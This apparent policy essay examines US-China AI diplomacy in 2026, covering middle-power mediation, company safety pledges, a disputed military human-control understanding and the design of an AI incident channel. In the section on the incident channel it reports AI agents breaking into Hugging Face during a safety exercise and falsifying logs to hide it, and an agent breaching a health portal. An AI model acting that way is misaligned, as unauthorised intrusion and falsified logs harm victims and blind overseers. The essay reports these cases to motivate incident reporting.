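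In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. American voters already want AI companies to meet safety standards, so scientists have an audience in the United States. But public pressure would fall mostly on the US government, because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

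### Middle powers as hosts and mediators

Capri thinks responsibility for AI safety has passed to middle powers, and he wants them to build new institutions modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under a treaty, member states would pool money, share equipment and jointly oversee risky technology. He says middle powers have already laid some of the groundwork. Japan led the G7 in writing voluntary principles in 2023, and the Council of Europe produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI in 2024. But that treaty does not cover national defence, where the rivalry between the United States and China is most dangerous.

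Capri also admits that most middle powers depend heavily on American technology companies to build and run their critical infrastructure. He expects them to align with Silicon Valley first, partly because they deeply mistrust Beijing, which would make them awkward mediators. The Netherlands, for example, has leverage over both rivals because ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But so far the Dutch government has used that leverage to restrict sales to China, at Washington's urging, so Chinese officials would have reason to see a Dutch proposal as an American one.

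Singapore has tried to stay on good terms with both countries and may be better placed to host talks. Its government organised meetings of scientists in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). Research priorities are a fairly easy subject, because countries can agree on what to study without agreeing to restrain themselves.

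Turobov argues that hosts gain influence because they help to set the agenda. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, works with the United States on technical standards and with China on its global AI initiative without adopting either country's whole approach. He and his Cambridge colleagues propose that countries judge one another's rules by "functional equivalence", meaning by their effects rather than their wording. ASEAN, for instance, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, whereas the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve and oversee such systems. Turobov thinks both arrangements let people examine and correct what the AI does.

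This could save negotiators years of argument over wording. A Chinese licensing system and an American testing law could both count as safeguards even if they looked nothing alike. But someone would still have to establish that they had equivalent effects. If Washington suspected that Chinese officials licensed every military project, it would want to inspect how the system worked, and verification would again be a problem.

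A host also cannot make a superpower send people with the authority to decide. In July 2026 all United Nations members were invited to Geneva for their first meeting devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

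Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. He points out that even in a fragmented world, states have recently agreed to UN treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation. He concludes that rivals may need only to see a shared threat, and he supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Its members would agree on how to define the worst dangers, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together.

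Greminger's examples show that many states can still write a treaty. But the United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in October 2025, and had not ratified the ocean treaty when that came into force in January 2026. Neither treaty required a great power to give up a possible military advantage. His compact could therefore work for common definitions and warnings, but a limit on advanced AI would be much harder.

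### Can companies set an example?

Unlike scientists and smaller states, AI companies can change how they build the technology. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The two commitments resembled the first exchange in Osgood's strategy. But both companies are American. Chinese officials would probably give the evaluators' reports little weight unless China had some say in choosing the evaluators, and neither company could let Chinese inspectors in without Washington's consent.

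Employees can put pressure on these companies. In July 2026 some published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A company cannot easily replace its best researchers, and they would be among the first to know if it broke a promise. But a letter alone does not bind their employers, and a Chinese engineer might take a greater personal risk by signing one.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In early October it was days old and the pledges on evaluators were weeks old, so there had been little time to carry any of them out.

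Anthropic's record shows how a voluntary promise can fail. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Announcing the change should damage its reputation less than breaking the pledge in secret would have. But a pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when Anthropic was no longer willing to pause alone. Anthropic may well keep the September promise, since admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead much less than pausing does, but that would not show that it would keep a promise that reduced its lead more.

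Xiao sees some convergence between companies in the two countries. The chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about evaluating and releasing advanced AI responsibly. She also cites, as evidence for the value of international cooperation, a Z.ai model that reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. But anyone can download that model, so using it did not require a Chinese company to trust an American one. At about the same time, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese security database reported what it called a backdoor.

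### The decisions that governments keep

Experts who had no part in eroding trust built it among themselves while relations between their governments were getting worse. The pessimists are therefore wrong if they mean that only those who eroded trust can rebuild any of it. But an AI agreement also depends on trust in what governments will do later. A Chinese official could trust every American at the Tsinghua dialogue and still expect the next president to leave the agreement. Only the American government can reduce that doubt, for instance by writing the agreement into law. Likewise, only the Chinese government can open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

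Scientists, smaller states and companies can reduce the work left to do once leaders want a deal. American scientists presented their case against missile shields at Pugwash in 1964, eight years before the treaty limiting them, so the argument was familiar when negotiations began. The five recognised nuclear powers spent ten years on a joint glossary of nuclear terms. American and Chinese experts have already written a glossary of AI terms, which their governments could use at their next meeting.

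## What do the US-China talks on AI show so far?

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI, on and off, since 2024, and the record of those talks can be used to test both views. If the pessimists are right, leaders who broke earlier commitments should agree only on things that require them to give up little, and a quarrel about another subject should stop the talks. If the optimists are right, small agreements should survive such quarrels and make larger ones easier.

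### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The two countries held only one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That year each country also co-sponsored a non-binding United Nations resolution on AI that the other had proposed.

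At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Official talks on AI did not resume, and Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers held none for more than two years after Geneva.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

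Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two leaders finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI. Late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet on what they had settled. It listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

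Bessent raised expectations on 10 November by saying that the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that this was their third meeting of the year.

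Both governments have put trade negotiators in charge of the dialogue. China's state-run CCTV News identified He and Bessent as its leaders in September. This gives the talks more weight than the Geneva meeting had, because both men are senior enough to take a problem straight to their presidents. But it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the talks. The truce in the tariff war lasts only until 10 January 2027, and China has previously broken off talks on nuclear weapons over a quarrel about Taiwan.

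### One dialogue, two names

The two governments describe what they agreed in different words. According to the American account, they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. China's statement of 26 September used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI". In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi spoke of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

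| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Human control, November 2026 | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes (Bessent, in an interview) | AI always remains under human control (Xi, in Xinhua's report) |

The difference in names is probably harmless for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist. If a later American administration returned to the researchers' meaning, it could claim that a channel for "SI incidents" did not cover an ordinary AI system that had broken into a power company. The Chinese wording would make that claim harder to defend.

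### What the presidents agreed about weapons

The difference over military AI is more serious. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

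The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, carried by Global Times (2026), in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The passage does not mention weapons or record any agreement by Trump. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the meeting includes the military understanding (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

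The public evidence for a military agreement is therefore an interview with one American official, Bessent. Trump gave him some support the same day by announcing "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but did not explain what they were. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment about nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent describes would cover far more kinds of military action, but China could deny having promised it. Xi's statement about the Spratly Islands caused years of recrimination even though he had made it in public.

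Bessent's wording also leaves open how much a human has to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on the announcement, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If a general orders 200 drones to attack an airfield and lets their software choose the targets, his order would be enough under the looser reading, but the stricter one would require someone to confirm all 200 strikes. The governments also have to decide which military actions count as major, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Monitoring would be very difficult because a drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that does not.

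Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the principle but told VOA that it needs clear limits. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. Without a list of decisions that only people may make, he argues, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike takes part in the decision but has little control over it. The United States is also seeking speed. In September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

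Each government may still want to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, chiefly to avoid an accidental war. If so, the understanding could hold without much trust, but it would change little.

### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. It is meant for emergencies like the one Xiao describes, in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the result for an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If the agents had entered a Chinese hospital's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States had sent them.

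A working channel would have to carry a warning through several steps:

1. A company discovers that its AI has caused an incident and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. Technical staff send the other government an agreed set of facts.
4. Their counterparts check what they can and advise their leaders how to respond.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The existing rules set different deadlines. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese cybersecurity rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents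 within hours. A Chinese official might therefore learn of an accident the same day, while an American official might wait two weeks or depend on the company to volunteer the information.

Even a strict reporting deadline does not help if the company doesn't know what its AI has done. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). For about a week, American officials would have had nothing to report to Beijing, even with a perfect line of communication.

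Experts disagree about the threshold for notifying the other country. Triolo expects that one trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold as soon as it crossed a border, but might never meet Chan's. A low threshold produces earlier warnings, but also many messages about minor faults and more embarrassment for the companies. The September agreement does not settle the matter, since Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose.

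Chinese negotiators seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary on the November agenda, argues that the two sides should first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They should then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary, and could be the hardest item for either government to accept. The commentary also quotes a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust before Washington acts. California can share its methods with Chinese officials, but under the US constitution it needs Congress's consent to make its own agreement with a foreign power.

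The channel would also need people who understand the technology. Triolo suggests placing them in the countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which are staffed day and night and exchange messages in fixed formats. Xiao would begin more modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

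Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. A state that ordered an attack would not report it, but might try to hide it by reporting an accident that never happened. The state receiving a report therefore has to judge whether to believe it.

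### Why a call may not be believed

Suppose American agents have entered the Chinese hospital's computers, and officials in Beijing see a 30 per cent chance that it was an accident. Washington then calls to explain that a test went wrong. If it would make this call after 80 per cent of accidents, but also after 40 per cent of real attacks as a cover story, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it was an accident rises only to 46 per cent.

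If Washington follows the call with technical records that a government could produce after 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, the chance that the incident was an accident rises from 46 to about 93 per cent. But the same records could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses it had found in the hospital's software, and the recipient could use both. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information. The company could partly solve this problem by stopping its agents at an agreed minute while the hospital's engineers watched. This would reveal little about the model, and a government that wanted the attack to succeed would be reluctant to allow it.

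Without good reporting from companies to their own government, a channel could make an accident look more like an attack than it would with no channel. In the example, if Washington does not call, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 30 per cent to about one in eight, because an honest government would usually have called. But Washington may be silent only because the company has not noticed anything.

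A channel between governments also helps only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon, even though the two ministries had set up a telephone link in 2008. Triolo believes that an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods. The declined call suggests that this depends on whether Chinese leaders see answering as a way to limit damage or as a concession.

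### Is anything working yet?

By early December 2026 neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was in operation, named the people who would run it or reported a test message. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish it. The US and Soviet governments signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line running by 30 August, about ten weeks later. By early December the plan for the AI channel was also about ten weeks old. The AI channel is harder to build, though, because it needs shared definitions and companies that report, while the hotline needed only reliable machines at both ends.

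It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that their teams had met several times, online and in person, to settle the agenda and the participants. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri that still described the session as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced since then that it was held, postponed or cancelled. Officials can meet without publicity, so the session may have taken place. But an unreported meeting cannot reassure people who were not there, which is one purpose of a dialogue.

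Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Abiri would have the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected, so both sides may already find the subject acceptable.

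The Group of 20 summit near Miami does not begin until 14 December, so it has not yet added anything to the talks. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time since May, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. Sources were already describing the summit as a backdrop for that meeting in July, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will also take up the leaders' time, leaving less for AI.

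### New restrictions during the talks

In September Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department imposed a rule that limits remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Before the rule, a company that could not legally buy a chip could use one in a third country. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

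Bessent's department and the State Department helped to draft these measures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the official in charge of building confidence with China was also helping to restrict it. He would see no contradiction, since in the interview where he announced the military understanding, he called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack that Americans see. His claim about attacks is too broad, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models.

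China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent reported few orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips. If those efforts succeed, a future agreement will be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer track nearly all new chips through TSMC.

The two countries also accuse each other of stealing from or spying on AI systems. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, US officials and companies argued about whether Chinese developers had used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Alibaba's ban on Claude came from a similar suspicion on the Chinese side.

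Access to each other's AI has also been shrinking. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models in September 2025, and a suspension in June 2026 cut off foreign users from some of them. The Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and has considered extra security reviews for Chinese AI models. Each measure may be sensible by itself, but together they reduce the number of people in each country who have direct experience of the other's AI.

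China and the United States have also built separate institutions. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington saw as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for the chip and AI industries. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. Trump told the APEC leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Around the same time, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump's two statements are compatible if he would accept rules he negotiates with Xi but not rules written by a larger body. But Beijing wants more countries to take part, and Yuyuan Tantian included that aim in its agenda for November.

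Xiao faults both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a threat in itself. Beijing has asked for serious technical discussion but, as of September, had not published clear aims of its own, which left the Americans to propose most of the agenda.

### Which view fits the record better?

Trump and Xi fought a tariff war in 2025 and are still competing over chips, yet they have restarted official talks on AI and agreed on a channel. This counts against the broadest pessimistic argument, that leaders with their records cannot agree on anything. The talks also survived a quarrel over the chip rule of November 2026. After the rule, Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. By contrast, China cut off military talks when Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan in 2022.

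The welcome may reflect self-interest more than trust. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg, in a report The Straits Times republished, that Trump was "Xi's best option" because other officials in the administration were pressing for more controls. On that reading, Xi was protecting his access to the American most likely to restrain those officials. A warm reception is also easy to give, so it is weak evidence of good faith.

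The content of the agreements fits the pessimists' narrower prediction. Nothing either government has published limits the development of AI or lets anyone inspect it. Both sides could carry out everything in the September fact sheet without delaying any model. If agreements are supposed to start small and grow, these have grown slowly. By November 2024, the two governments had already held one round of talks and issued a shared statement on nuclear weapons. Since then, they have added a channel that may not be working yet and an understanding that only one side has described.

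Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore not want to freeze the current ranking, while the United States would not want to give up its lead. McGuire still saw some use in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of each side misreading the other.

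The Shenzhen meeting produced no published commitments beyond those made in September, which is consistent with his view. But two months is a short test, and a relationship's limits can change. In 1963, fear from the missile crisis made both leaders readier for a treaty. The Hugging Face break-in was a much smaller shock, and it involved two American companies.

American politics could loosen or tighten the limits. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter controls on chips. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If the United States restrained its own companies, it would have something substantial to offer China, although China might accept the benefit and continue developing advanced AI.

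Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant to reassure Xi, but he has only about two years left in office. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but concluded that no summit would change the American decision to compete with China. If officials in Beijing share his opinion, they will value the dialogue while Trump is in office and plan for its end. They would learn more about American reliability if Washington promptly called them about an accident that embarrassed an American company than they would from another warm meeting in Miami.
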